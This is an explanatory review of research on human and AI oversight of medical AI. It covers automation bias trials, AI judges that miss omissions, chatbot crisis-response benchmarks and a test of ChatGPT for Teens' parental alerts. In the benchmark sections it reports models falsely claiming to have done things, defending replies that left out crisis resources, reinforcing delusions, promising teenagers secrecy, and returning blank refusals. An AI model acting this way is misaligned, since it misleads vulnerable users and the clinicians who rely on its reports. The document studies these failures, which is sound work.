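*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 paper by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, describes a trial of 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Three other doctors scored the reasoning without knowing which group each participant was in.

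Doctors given sound recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given some flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because three of the second group's six recommendations were sound. If the second group did as well as the first on those three cases, it scored about 28 points lower on the other three.

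Using the AI was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the doctors in each group chose to consult it. They had an average of 12.5 minutes for each case, compared with Maya's 18 seconds, so having time to think did not protect them. The trial can't show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. It also can't show whether a tool that is wrong half the time is worse than none, because no group worked without AI.

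*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulation with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, while incorrect advice lowered their accuracy below their unaided baseline.

The largest measured effect comes from breast imaging. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

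| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience more than doubled how often readers resisted a wrong suggestion, but the most experienced group still got more than half of those cases wrong. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a smaller simulation in breast imaging, also found that more advanced training greatly reduced automation bias. Only about 20 junior doctors took part, so the size of that effect is very uncertain.

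In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians made the right diagnosis 62.5% of the time when the software's suggestion was correct and 40.0% when it was not. They tended to feel more confident with the software, whether or not it was right, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

Reviewers may also accept wrong advice when they think a person wrote it. In an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues, humans wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that wrong advice reduced accuracy whatever its label. Maya might therefore approve a colleague's bad draft as readily as an AI's. However, an AI system can repeat the same mistake across thousands of replies, while a colleague writes perhaps a few dozen a day.

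A trial in lung pathology looks much more reassuring. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) compared pathologists' diagnoses with and without AI help. Pathologists were more accurate overall with AI help, and they adopted an AI error to the patient's detriment in only 12 observations (0.2%).

That figure and Dratsch's measure different things. The 0.2% is a share of all AI-assisted observations, most of which probably contained no AI error to catch. An AI that erred once in 300 cases would produce about the same figure even if reviewers missed two thirds of its errors. The harm in a service depends on how often the AI is wrong multiplied by how often reviewers miss the error. The pathology trial is therefore good evidence that an accurate tool can help specialists, but it isn't good evidence that they would protect patients if the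 tool were inaccurate.

Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 doctors, in which those with access to a language model had a median score of 76% and those without it 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without access. The doctors who had the model evidently missed most of the benefit it could have given them, so simply telling reviewers to distrust the AI would probably not improve their decisions.

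### What might make reviewers better

Sterz and colleagues suggest that reviewers form their own view before seeing the AI's answer, and one trial has partly tested this. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, compared workflows for 70 clinicians in which the AI gave either the first or the second opinion. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), both workflows improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, and clinicians working with the AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone. Better overall diagnosis does not establish that clinicians catch more AI errors, so the advantage of deciding first remains unproven for a reviewer like Maya.

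*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites a trial in which cognitive forcing, a set of techniques that make people stop and reconsider, did not reduce diagnostic errors among medical students. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends an independent first assessment, practice with deliberately wrong AI advice, and a pause when the AI conflicts with the patient's condition. These proposals are reasonable, but the article does not test them.

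If Maya had to write a whole answer before seeing the draft, she would also lose most of the time that the drafts save. A clinic could instead ask her only whether the patient's message is urgent before showing her the draft. Two of the four errors in Biro's study were missed emergencies, so this question could catch some of the worst cases. Nobody appears to have tested it in a trial.

There is better evidence for showing reviewers how far to trust each answer. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained doctors six cases with ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a traffic light with a numerical rating. Each rating was the average of ratings from three AI models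 from different families. Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This trial is the most direct evidence that a design change can reduce automation bias, although the true gain could be very small. It can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the general accuracy figure. The planted errors may also have been easier for the method to flag, because the three other models would not necessarily make the same mistake that a researcher had inserted. If all the models made the same natural error, the light could be green and the doctor might trust the wrong answer even more.

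*Complementary Vulnerabilities* focuses on whether two checkers fail on the same cases, and proposes that health systems audit this. Suppose an AI and a clinician, each working alone, get 10% of cases wrong. If their errors are independent, both fail on 1% of cases, but if they find the same cases hard, both could fail on as many as 10%. Their individual accuracy rates would be the same either way. In practice the clinician also sees the AI's answer, which can lead them to repeat errors they would not have made alone.

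Explanations are a more popular remedy, but the evidence for them is weaker. *From model failure to system harm* describes a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI advice reduced diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 points, and image-based explanations did not significantly protect against this. Warnings may not be enough either. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites research in which clinicians followed wrong advice on chest X-rays even after being told the system was unreliable. The EU's AI Act calls for overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but awareness alone seems unlikely to prevent it.

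Software can instead point to the passages that need attention. *CARE* (2026) flags likely omissions and invented statements in AI summaries of medical documents. In a preliminary randomised test with three clinicians, its flags marked 56.7% of the true omissions, and the clinicians found another 22.3% themselves. But the 56.7% counts every correct flag, including any that a clinician dismissed and that therefore wouldn't help the patient. The clinicians independently highlighted only about half of the flagged omissions.

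A manager could also put known errors into Maya's queue and count how many she catches. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) proposes establishing the right answer independently, introducing one known error, and comparing an ordinary review with one in which the reviewer is told to look for mistakes. Its example comes from organic chemistry, and the paper says the procedure would need to be validated with clinical cases before being used in patient care.

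Such a test needs many planted errors to estimate a reviewer's catch rate precisely. If Maya catches 15 of 20, her true catch rate could be from about 51% to 91%, at 95% confidence. Catching 75 of 100 narrows the range to roughly 65–83%. The planted errors must also be as hard to spot as real ones, and the software must stop any she approves from reaching a patient. Planting errors may also keep reviewers alert by making errors less rare, but this is still a hypothesis.

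The argument for limiting caseload is based mostly on calculations of reading time. Biro and Qazi gave every participant the same number of cases, so their results can't show how many more errors reviewers would catch with a lighter load. Qazi's doctors had 12 minutes per case, and their results suggest that a limit may not be enough.

### A second AI as reviewer

AI checkers don't get tired, and on some tasks they catch about as many errors as people do. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a test on 200 radiology reports with planted errors, including omissions and left-right mix-ups. GPT-4 caught 82.7% of the errors, senior radiologists 89.3%, and less senior doctors 80.0%. GPT-4 took 3.5 seconds per report, while the fastest human took 25.1 seconds.

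Combining different kinds of checker can catch even more errors. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) planted faults in records of an AI agent's clinical actions. A majority vote among AI judges caught 87% of the faults, a program that applied fixed rules caught 71%, and the two together caught 97%. The original benchmark's grader had accepted all 38 cases in which the agent skipped a required laboratory check. Fixed rules suit this kind of fault because someone can specify the required step in advance.

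Missing information is much harder for an AI to notice when nobody has specified what should be there. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, built 500 pairs of clinical notes, each with a clean note and a version containing one error, and tested whether an AI judge would score the flawed note lower. Across eight designs, the judges reached 0.79–0.94 when the error was an addition or alteration, but only 0.50–0.63 when it was an omission. Guessing would give 0.5. Rewording the instructions or taking a vote didn't solve the problem.

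The AI performed better when it first listed the facts in the consultation and then looked for each one in the note. The more sensitive of two such methods flagged 36.9% of notes with omissions and 6.2% of clean notes. If 154 of 1,000 notes had an omission, the rate in *One note in three*, this method would catch about 57 of them, miss about 97, and wrongly flag about 52 clean notes. These counts are only an illustration, because Fox and colleagues found that thresholds from their benchmark did not transfer to notes from real products.

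Human reviewers may have different weaknesses from AI checkers. Fox and colleagues point out that the doctors in Biro's study caught omissions at roughly the same rate as factual errors, which would make them a useful complement to an AI checker. But four planted errors are too few to establish this, and *For the record* suggests that people, too, find omissions especially hard to spot.

Most of these studies measure what the second AI detects without testing how people respond to its warnings. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) describes a checker for the kind of message Maya reviews, which compares drafts with similar local cases. The added context helped the checker find more errors with fewer false alarms. Repeating Biro's experiment with this checker could show whether doctors would send fewer faulty replies.

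### Green's case against relying on the reviewer

Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms, and argues that people can't reliably do what these policies ask of them. Some policies restrict fully automated decisions, but an agency can comply by having a person rubber-stamp the output. Others rely on human discretion, but US judges who override risk scores often do so to detain more people, and often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. The strictest policies require "meaningful" oversight, in which the person can override the algorithm, understands it and does not depend on it, but Green cites evidence that automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify the output.

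The second flaw is that if people wrongly assume that oversight works, requiring it makes a faulty system look safe enough to adopt. When something goes wrong, the requirement also shifts blame from the agency leaders who chose the algorithm and designed the work around it to the frontline employee who had the final say.

The argument is about governments, but Green notes that much of it applies elsewhere, and it fits Maya's clinic closely. If the man with kidney disease comes to harm, the clinic can point out that a clinician approved the reply, without mentioning that it gave her 18 seconds to do so. Sellers of AI scribes can offer similar reassurance by saying that a clinician signs every note.

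Green would require an agency to justify its use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to obtain public approval before using it. If the algorithm needs constant correction, the agency should improve it or stop using it. Green does not propose simply removing the human reviewer.

Oversight is a design problem, on this view, and may work under one arrangement even if it fails under another. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* treats it this way in recommending that health systems audit where clinicians and AI err together. The traffic-light trial also supports this view, since doctors did better when the researchers changed what the doctors saw. Green's own survey includes an exception, an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Pennsylvania in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors.

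Green also wants evidence for each form of oversight, so the two positions differ mainly over what a company may do before it has that evidence. Green's approach of testing first is safer for products that answer questions about chest pain or drug doses. Such testing is not a heavy burden either, since Biro needed only 20 doctors and 18 drafts to expose a serious weakness.

On the first flaw, the experiments strongly support Green against any policy that treats a reviewer's presence as sufficient, but they don't support the broader claim that review is useless. Suppose an AI drafts 1,000 replies a day and ten are dangerous. Reviewers who catch a third of them would stop about three, which is worthwhile. Halving the AI's error rate would prevent five even without review, so a company that spends its whole safety budget on having people approve replies may be spending it badly. If better design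 raised the catch rate to two thirds, review would stop six or seven.

Green's critique and the experiments both concern the checking of single outputs, so neither counts against rescuing users or watching the whole system.

The experiments show that competent, trained doctors miss AI errors under ordinary conditions, so it is unfair to treat each miss as personal negligence. They can't show whether companies and courts actually shift responsibility onto reviewers. That would take records of who faced discipline, lawsuits or dismissal after an AI error reached a patient.

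## Tests of chatbots with simulated users in danger

In most consumer products, the chatbot's reply is the only help a user in danger will get, so researchers test it with simulated users. In tests from 2026, the better models usually recognised open statements of suicidal thoughts and offered some way to reach human help. They did worse when the signs of danger were indirect. In one test, ChatGPT's teen version rarely alerted parents.

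### From no referral to an incomplete one

In August 2025, researchers reported a test of 29 chatbots with messages from a simulated suicidal user. Scienceline's *Chatbots created for mental health support are struggling* (2026) reports that 24 were mental health care products and the others were general models such as ChatGPT and Gemini. The researchers rated each chatbot adequate, marginal or inadequate, depending on whether and how it intervened, for example by suggesting a crisis hotline. None met the full standard, according to *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis* (Moen, 2026), an app maker's summary of published tests.

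In August 2026, Transluce, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared 77 model variants from May 2024 to July 2026 under the same conditions. It used software to simulate 157 users in more than 50,000 conversations, which averaged about 20 messages. AI judges scored each conversation for 14 behaviours that more than 30 clinical experts had helped to define. The newer models almost never endorsed or assisted suicide, and they directed users to human support more often than older models did. The newest ones reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2–36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69–82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5.

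The remaining failures often occurred when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task. Recent models still helped with a story when the details suggested that it was about the user's own suicide. A benchmark from the company mpathic used 300 role plays of 10–15 turns, designed by 50 clinicians. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that models in this benchmark also handled explicit suicide risk better than less obvious cases. They did worse on eating disorders, which a user may describe as dieting or fitness.

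Scale AI's *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) measures more than whether a chatbot refers the user to help. It tested 25 models from ten companies, including GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5.1, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. The user sends one message in 299 of these and three in nearly all the others. Each conversation has its own checklist of about ten criteria, weighted by importance. An AI drafted most of the checklists, and the clinicians reworded 88.5% of the drafted criteria and added many of their own. Three AI judges vote on whether the chatbot's last reply meets each criterion.

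The median model met 71.4% of the weighted criteria, and the best, Muse Spark 1.2, met 88.4%. Models were good at avoiding harm but much weaker at giving help.

| What the reply should do | Median model | Best model on this point |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid shaming or lecturing the user | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoid harmful suggestions | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Respond with compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognise the distress | 82.5% | 93.3% |
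| Give the right crisis resources | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| Offer steps that reduce the distress | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Say that it is not a clinician | 8.3% | 84.6% |

The benchmark's best-known figure is that models missed at least one criterion for crisis resources in 35.3% of the conversations where they met every criterion for recognising the crisis. A chatbot could miss a criterion by giving general advice to seek help when the clinician had asked for a specific service. UA.News' *Chatbots failed to direct people in crisis to help*, which summarises a TIME article, misreads the figure to mean that the chatbots offered no useful resources.

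Rein and colleagues therefore examined 200 of these conversations more closely. The chatbot had encouraged the user to contact human help in 94.5% of them, and had named a crisis line or emergency service in 77%. It offered no route to help in only 5.5%, which is about 2% of all crises the models had recognised. In a further 12.5%, the chatbot gave a route to help only in an earlier reply, and the judges score only the last one. A real user could scroll up to find it, although someone in distress might not.

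The 2% figure excludes about a third of the conversations, in which the model missed at least one recognition criterion. Some of those replies may have been sensible, since the clinicians disagreed about whether a reply has to acknowledge the danger explicitly or can just address it. Others were not, and Llama 4 Maverick, the weakest model, met only 20% of the recognition criteria. The share of all conversations without any route to help is therefore probably higher than 2%.

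The models are capable of giving most of the help they left out. When Rein and colleagues gave them a criterion and asked which of two replies met it, they usually chose correctly. Without the criterion, they mostly chose their own reply over the clinician's and often defended leaving out the resource. Some of these disagreements may be reasonable, because a checklist does not prove what helps a person in crisis. It is harder to defend the models scoring about the same (70–72%) whether the user was thinking about suicide, planning it or already acting.

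### Whether an AI can judge the replies

Longer replies score better on DistressBench because they have more chances to meet a criterion. Muse Spark 1.2's typical reply was 747 words, compared with 320 for the typical model, and adjusting for length moves it from first place to seventh. The adjustment may be too harsh, since a safety plan takes up space, but someone in a crisis may not read 747 words.

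VERA-MH, a benchmark from the US mental health company Spring Health, rates whether a chatbot detects possible risk, asks about it directly, guides the user to human care, holds a supportive conversation and respects the limits of an AI. A reply loses marks if it overwhelms the user with resources. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, a 2026 study by Bentley, Belli and colleagues, compared an AI's ratings with clinicians' ratings before relying on the AI to make them.

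In one study, three language models played ten user profiles, with risk levels from none to immediate, in 90 conversations of up to 20 turns with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro. Three clinicians from a group of six rated each conversation without knowing which chatbot it came from. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the clinicians' agreement with each other was 0.77, and an AI judge's agreement with their consensus was 0.81.

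The AI could therefore apply this rubric about as consistently as the clinicians. The study does not establish that the rubric identifies the chatbots that keep people safest. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health and had trained together on the rubric, so outside clinicians might agree less.

DistressBench's judges also agreed well with clinicians on individual criteria. Fox and colleagues found that AI judges have trouble with omissions, but both benchmarks give the judge specific criteria to check, which should reduce this problem. When Rein and colleagues asked their clinicians whether they would send a whole reply to the user, however, the clinicians agreed with one another barely more than expected by chance. A high score means that a reply contains the items on the checklist, but nobody has yet shown that a clinician would approve of a high-scoring reply.

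### Urgent symptoms in routine requests

None of these benchmarks covers a case like that of Ruth, who mentioned chest pain while asking about her tablets. *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), from Amazon's health AI group, comes much closer. In it, a simulated patient with a medical record asks an AI agent for help with tasks such as appointments and prescriptions, and the agent has 15 tools it can use. Ten models from four families each faced the same 1,200 multi-turn scenarios. A panel of AI judges scored them on 102 criteria, and its scores were the same as clinicians' scores or one level away 79–93% of the time.

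The models differed most on triage, which the weakest passed in 32% of cases and the strongest in 88%. Agents often carried out an administrative request without asking about symptoms, which is how a refill chatbot would fail Ruth. The scenarios range from simple administration to complex medical problems, so not every failed triage is a missed emergency. The strongest models failed on clinical safety in only 1–3% of cases, but some of these were emergencies in which the agent left out crisis resources.

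The weakest models also claimed to have done things they had not done. If a chatbot falsely says it has alerted the pharmacist, Ruth might not call an ambulance, so testers have to check the alert log as well as what the chatbot says.

Faults can also lie in the app around the model. Moen describes a test in which a consumer health chatbot, apparently OpenAI's ChatGPT Health, showed its crisis banner for only 4 of 14 written cases of suicidal thoughts. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 8% to 58%. Even 58% would be far too low for a notice that users and their families may rely on.

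Tests often miss this kind of fault because researchers usually send messages straight to the model through a developer interface, where no banner appears. Transluce, which had special access to the consumer apps, found that apart from the banners, the apps were not generally safer than the same models accessed through the developer interface. Testing only the model therefore leaves out the main protection the app adds.

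### Why long conversations are harder

A language model bases each reply on the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. After an hour of warm agreement, it is most likely to continue agreeing, and suddenly asking about suicide would not match the earlier tone. The safety instructions at the start also become a smaller share of the model's input as the conversation grows. If the conversation becomes too long for the model to process at once, an early disclosure may no longer be part of that input. The user may also reveal the danger in pieces, none of which is alarming alone.

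There is some evidence that chatbots perform worse in longer conversations. MindEval, a benchmark from the company Sword Health, simulates therapy sessions and scores the whole conversation. One of its developers, posting online as RicardoRei (2025), reported that 12 leading models did worse over 40 turns than over 20, and worse when symptoms were severe. On DistressBench, models averaged 68.5% on conversations with several messages and 74.2% on those with one. Rein and colleagues do not attribute this gap to length, because the two sets contained different conversations and the longer ones may have had harder problems or stricter checklists.

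They also had testers try to get unsafe replies from one model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, in 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each. The model broke at least one safety rule in 18 of them. In 15 it went along with a user in crisis instead of intervening, and in ten it reinforced psychosis. These failures are serious, but they don't prove that the model's safeguards weakened as the conversations went on. A model with a constant 5.6% chance of breaking a rule in each reply would break at least one in about 90% of 40-reply conversations (1 − 0.944^40 ≈ 0.90).

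A test for weakening has to put the same disclosure early in some conversations and late in others. The wording and the simulated user should stay the same. The tested model must write all its own replies, because another model's replies would give it a different history. Some of the long conversations should be about a neutral topic, such as homework, and others about the user's feelings. If the chatbot fails only after the emotional ones, the cause is probably the relationship that has built up rather than the conversation's length.

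The simulated user should also be able to react. In DistressBench the user's messages are fixed, so the user can't become more desperate or refuse a hotline. Testers also need enough conversations to detect changes in the chatbot's behavior. If it offers a crisis line 90% of the time early on and 80% later, they need about 200 conversations of each length for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

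Finding where a conversation goes wrong requires judging each reply separately. Rein and colleagues tried this, but their clinicians agreed on which replies were safe only about as often as expected by chance, and the researchers withdrew the measure. A narrower question, such as whether the reply offers a way to reach human help, would probably get more reliable answers.

### The test of alerts to parents

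Most tests examine only the chatbot's reply, but Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that campaigns for children's safety online, also tested whether anyone else learned of the danger. Its Youth AI Safety Institute, which is partly funded by the OpenAI Foundation, examined ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched on 18 August 2026. If the software flags a conversation, OpenAI employees review it before alerting a linked parent. The company told Engadget (*Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*) that it aims to do so within an hour of the message.

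The institute created at least a dozen teen accounts and linked each to a parent account. Its testers then wrote openly about suicidal intent, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour. Indiana Public Media's *ChatGPT for Teens rated unacceptable risk* (2026) reports that no parent account received an alert during these sessions. The institute's wider testing triggered four alerts, three about suicide or self-harm and one about an eating disorder, all from accounts with longer conversation histories.

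OpenAI told the institute after the test that alerts work only once the accounts have been linked for three hours. The institute replied that only some of its accounts were within that period, and stood by its findings. OpenAI also told Engadget that a technical issue may have delayed messages, and a spokesman told NPR that the company had serious concerns about the method, as KJZZ's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) reports. Yeni Safak's *ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk,' study warns* says the institute had checked with OpenAI before testing that the teen features were fully launched.

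OpenAI's objection has some merit. If only six of the accounts had been linked for long enough, a system that alerted parents in 39% of such cases would still have a 5% chance of sending no alerts, so the test can't rule out a system that works some of the time. It is still strong evidence against a reliable system. If each alert had a 90% chance of arriving, the chance of six failures in a row would be one in a million, unless a single fault had affected them all.

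The delay also means that a parent who links the accounts because she is worried about her son would have no protection for the first three hours, and she might not know it.

CNA reports that the institute found alerts often came late or not at all, but doesn't say how late. In October 2025, a father who tried OpenAI's first parental controls received his alert 24 hours after the conversation, according to LiFO's *ChatGPT*. He had also got round the controls within five minutes by logging out and creating a new account. Since OpenAI aims to alert parents within an hour, testers should monitor the parent's account for at least several hours after the last message and record when each alert arrives. Even then, they can't tell whether the detector, the reviewer or the notification system caused a missing alert unless OpenAI shares its records.

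To test the replies, the institute wrote 390 mental health prompts, and three child psychiatrists judged that 201 of them called for a crisis response. ChatGPT gave a hotline number in 33% of those cases before the launch, and the teen version gave one in 23%. The share of replies that mentioned a specific medical or mental health professional fell from 68% to 58%. If each prompt ran once, chance alone probably doesn't explain the drop in replies with a hotline number, though the true drop could be as small as one percentage point.

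Indiana Public Media reports that the chatbot missed more than a quarter of the crisis referrals it should have made, counting all kinds, so the figures above don't mean that 77% of the teenagers got no referral. The institute's target was 95%, and Mint's *Is ChatGPT safe for teens?* (2026) reports that the chatbot fell short of it in three of five categories of harm.

Tom Siegel, who runs the institute, told NPR that answers in a crisis had become shorter and better in substance. The shorter length could partly explain why fewer of them included a hotline, since length strongly affects DistressBench scores. In one of the good answers, the chatbot recognised a physical danger when a simulated teenager described a stopped period, near-fainting and a fluttering heartbeat after purging, and it told her to tell her mother and see a paediatrician. But *ChatGPT For Teens Deemed Unacceptable Risk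 In New AI Safety Audit* (Leong, 2026) reports that it also assured some teenagers that it would keep their secrets. That assurance could discourage them from telling a parent themselves, and it is untrue if an alert is on its way.

None of this protects a teenager whom the software classifies as an adult. Mint reports that accounts registered to adults did not switch to the teen version even after the user claimed to be 13. On 30 October, OpenAI said it had strengthened its age prediction.

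An update can therefore make a chatbot worse in one respect while improving it in others. In another example, from DistressBench, Claude Fable 5.1 scored higher overall than Fable 5, but only because it left fewer messages unanswered. On the conversations both versions answered, Fable 5.1 scored 72.6%, down from 74.9% for Fable 5. Companies need to repeat their tests with every new version, and outside testers struggle to keep up. When Rein and colleagues wanted to check their results with other AI judges, four of the candidate models were no longer available.

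### False alarms

A chatbot could do well on many of these tests by treating everyone as suicidal. Every user in DistressBench is in distress, so a chatbot would lose no marks if it also gave a crisis line to people asking for recipes. According to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), most evaluations in this field have focused on emergencies, which leaves a gap in what researchers know about ordinary conversations. OpenAI built the benchmark with more than 80 mental health experts to help fill that gap.

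VERA-MH counts false alarms. Some of its simulated users are at no risk, and a chatbot that flags them gets a rating of "suboptimal but low potential for harm". That rating is reasonable when the flag only leads to an unnecessary question or a phone number. It would be too lenient for an alert to a parent, where a false alarm does more harm. Saltz and Leibowicz add that people labeled high-risk who are no longer in acute distress may suffer undue harm in the mental health system.

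Common Sense Media's other 189 prompts, which did not call for a crisis response, are suitable for measuring false alarms. Good test cases would be harmless but resemble real danger, such as a student's essay on suicide in *Hamlet* or a widow who says she can't go on like this with the paperwork. Because so few users are in danger, most of a general chatbot's flags will be wrong unless its detector has a specificity of about 99.9%, meaning that it flags only about one in 1,000 harmless conversations. Establishing that figure with 95% confidence would take a much larger test, of about 3,000 harmless conversations with no false alarms.

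Safety filters can also trigger in the wrong conversations and leave the user with no reply. Claude Fable 5 returned a blank final reply in 7.5% of its DistressBench attempts. This happened in 34.2% of the conversations in which the user became increasingly agitated, but in only 0.8% of those about planning suicide. A benchmark that scores every refusal as safe would have counted each blank reply as a success. Rein and colleagues could not determine whether the filter belonged to Anthropic, the model's developer, or to the service they used to access the model, and people who use Anthropic's own app may never encounter it.

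### Whether a real person would act on the referral

Tests with simulated users can't show whether a real person would call a crisis number. In the VERA-MH study, clinicians gave the simulated users mixed ratings for realism, and the users did not always show the level of risk the researchers intended. Saltz and Leibowicz report that some people who have been suicidal avoid helplines because they fear being held in a psychiatric ward against their will, while others don't know that helplines exist. A chatbot that asks what is stopping the user from calling might help more than one that repeats the number, and VERA-MH gives credit for asking.

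Kelly Zuromski of Crisis Text Line, a US text-message support service, told TIME that people have contacted the service after learning of it from chatbots, UA.News reports. She added that it is still unclear how well such referrals work. Measuring how often they lead to contact would require both the service's count of people who arrive this way and data that only the chatbot companies have on how many users saw its number.

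## Clinical studies in which clinicians supervise the AI

In some clinical studies, real patients have talked to a medical chatbot while clinicians supervised it. In a study of 100 patients at a Boston clinic, the supervisors never had to stop a conversation. In another trial, staff had to correct a therapy chatbot at least 13 times. Neither result shows that the chatbot would be safe without supervision.

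The studies differ in when a clinician looks at the AI's work and what she can still change.

| System | When a clinician looks | What the clinician can do |
|---|---|---|
| AMIE | Live, throughout the conversation | Stop the chat, and correct errors with the patient straight afterwards |
| Therabot | While the participant is using it | Contact the participant |
| Mo | Within 15 minutes of each reply | Edit the reply, stop the chat or take over |
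| g-AMIE | After the conversation, before the patient gets any advice | Edit and approve the advice, or arrange another consultation |
| Doctronic, first phase | After the AI recommends a renewal, before the pharmacy receives it | Approve or refuse the renewal |

### A doctor watching every conversation

AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a Google research chatbot that takes a patient's history and suggests diagnoses. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* describes its use between April and November 2025 at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients who had booked an urgent appointment chatted with AMIE by text up to five days beforehand. At the end of the chat, AMIE listed possible diagnoses for them to discuss with their doctor, who was due to receive the transcript and a summary.

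Seven internal medicine specialists shared the job of safety supervisor. The supervisor watched the patient's screen over a video call, with her camera and microphone off. She had to stop the patient's chat with the AI if she was immediately concerned that someone might come to harm, if the chat caused the patient significant distress, if she saw a potential for clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. Afterwards she spoke to the patient on the same call to answer questions and correct any errors. The researchers tried this with ten patients, then paused recruitment while they checked all the data.

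Of the 140 people who agreed by phone to take part, 114 started a conversation and 100 completed one. Technical failures and departures from the protocol accounted for 12 of the 14 incomplete conversations. The other two people wanted to discuss problems the study excluded, one related to pregnancy and the other to mental health, although the clinic had recorded a different complaint for each.

The supervisors stopped none of the 100 conversations, but they spoke to three patients about something in the chat. One supervisor asked about symptoms and ruled out a possible emergency. Another explained when the patient should seek emergency care, which a patient using AMIE alone might not have learned. The third corrected a message in which AMIE had described a past operation as upcoming.

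AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis for 90% of the 98 patients who also attended their appointment, and its first suggestion was right for 56%. Three doctors established the final diagnoses from medical records eight weeks later. Evaluators who did not know the source of each treatment plan found no significant difference in safety between AMIE's plans and the treating doctors', but rated the doctors' plans as more practical and cost-effective. The treating doctors had the advantage of examining the patient and reading both the medical record and AMIE's transcript. AMIE's treatment plans stayed in the research files, so the study did not test what happens when patients follow them.

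The handoff to the patient's own doctor was less reliable. In 16 of the 60 surveys they completed, doctors reported that they had no chance to read the transcript or summary before the appointment. AMIE was not connected to the clinic's record system, so staff had to email the documents.

Live supervision gives a clinician the best chance of stopping harm as it happens, but it takes one doctor for every conversation. The study also did not measure how well the supervisors would have spotted a dangerous reply, and nobody planted errors to test them. Their attention may have declined over time, as it did for Mackworth's volunteers.

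### Checking replies within minutes

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes Mo, Alan Health's chatbot. Patients choose whether to use Mo, and the service excludes high-risk conversations. The supervising doctor has up to 15 minutes to rate each reply. Each conversation has an assigned general practitioner, who later reviews the whole transcript and writes a summary for the patient.

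Fifteen minutes is quick enough for most questions about a rash, but it could be too slow for chest pain like Ruth's if the patient can read a false reassurance before the doctor does. The deadline also means a doctor must be available whenever the chatbot is, which Vedadi and colleagues regard as the main limit on services such as Mo and Therabot.

In a randomised trial of Therabot published in 2025, clinicians monitored its replies and a separate model screened messages for signs of a crisis. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reports that staff had to intervene 13 times to correct problems such as inappropriate medical advice and to give safety guidance. This happened even though the trial excluded people with suicidal thoughts, severe depression, mania or psychosis.

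Thirteen corrections may be few compared with the number of messages Therabot sent. But without staff, the bad advice to those participants would have gone uncorrected. Any benefit in the trial therefore came from Therabot and its supervisors together, and the results can't be used to judge how well Therabot would do alone.

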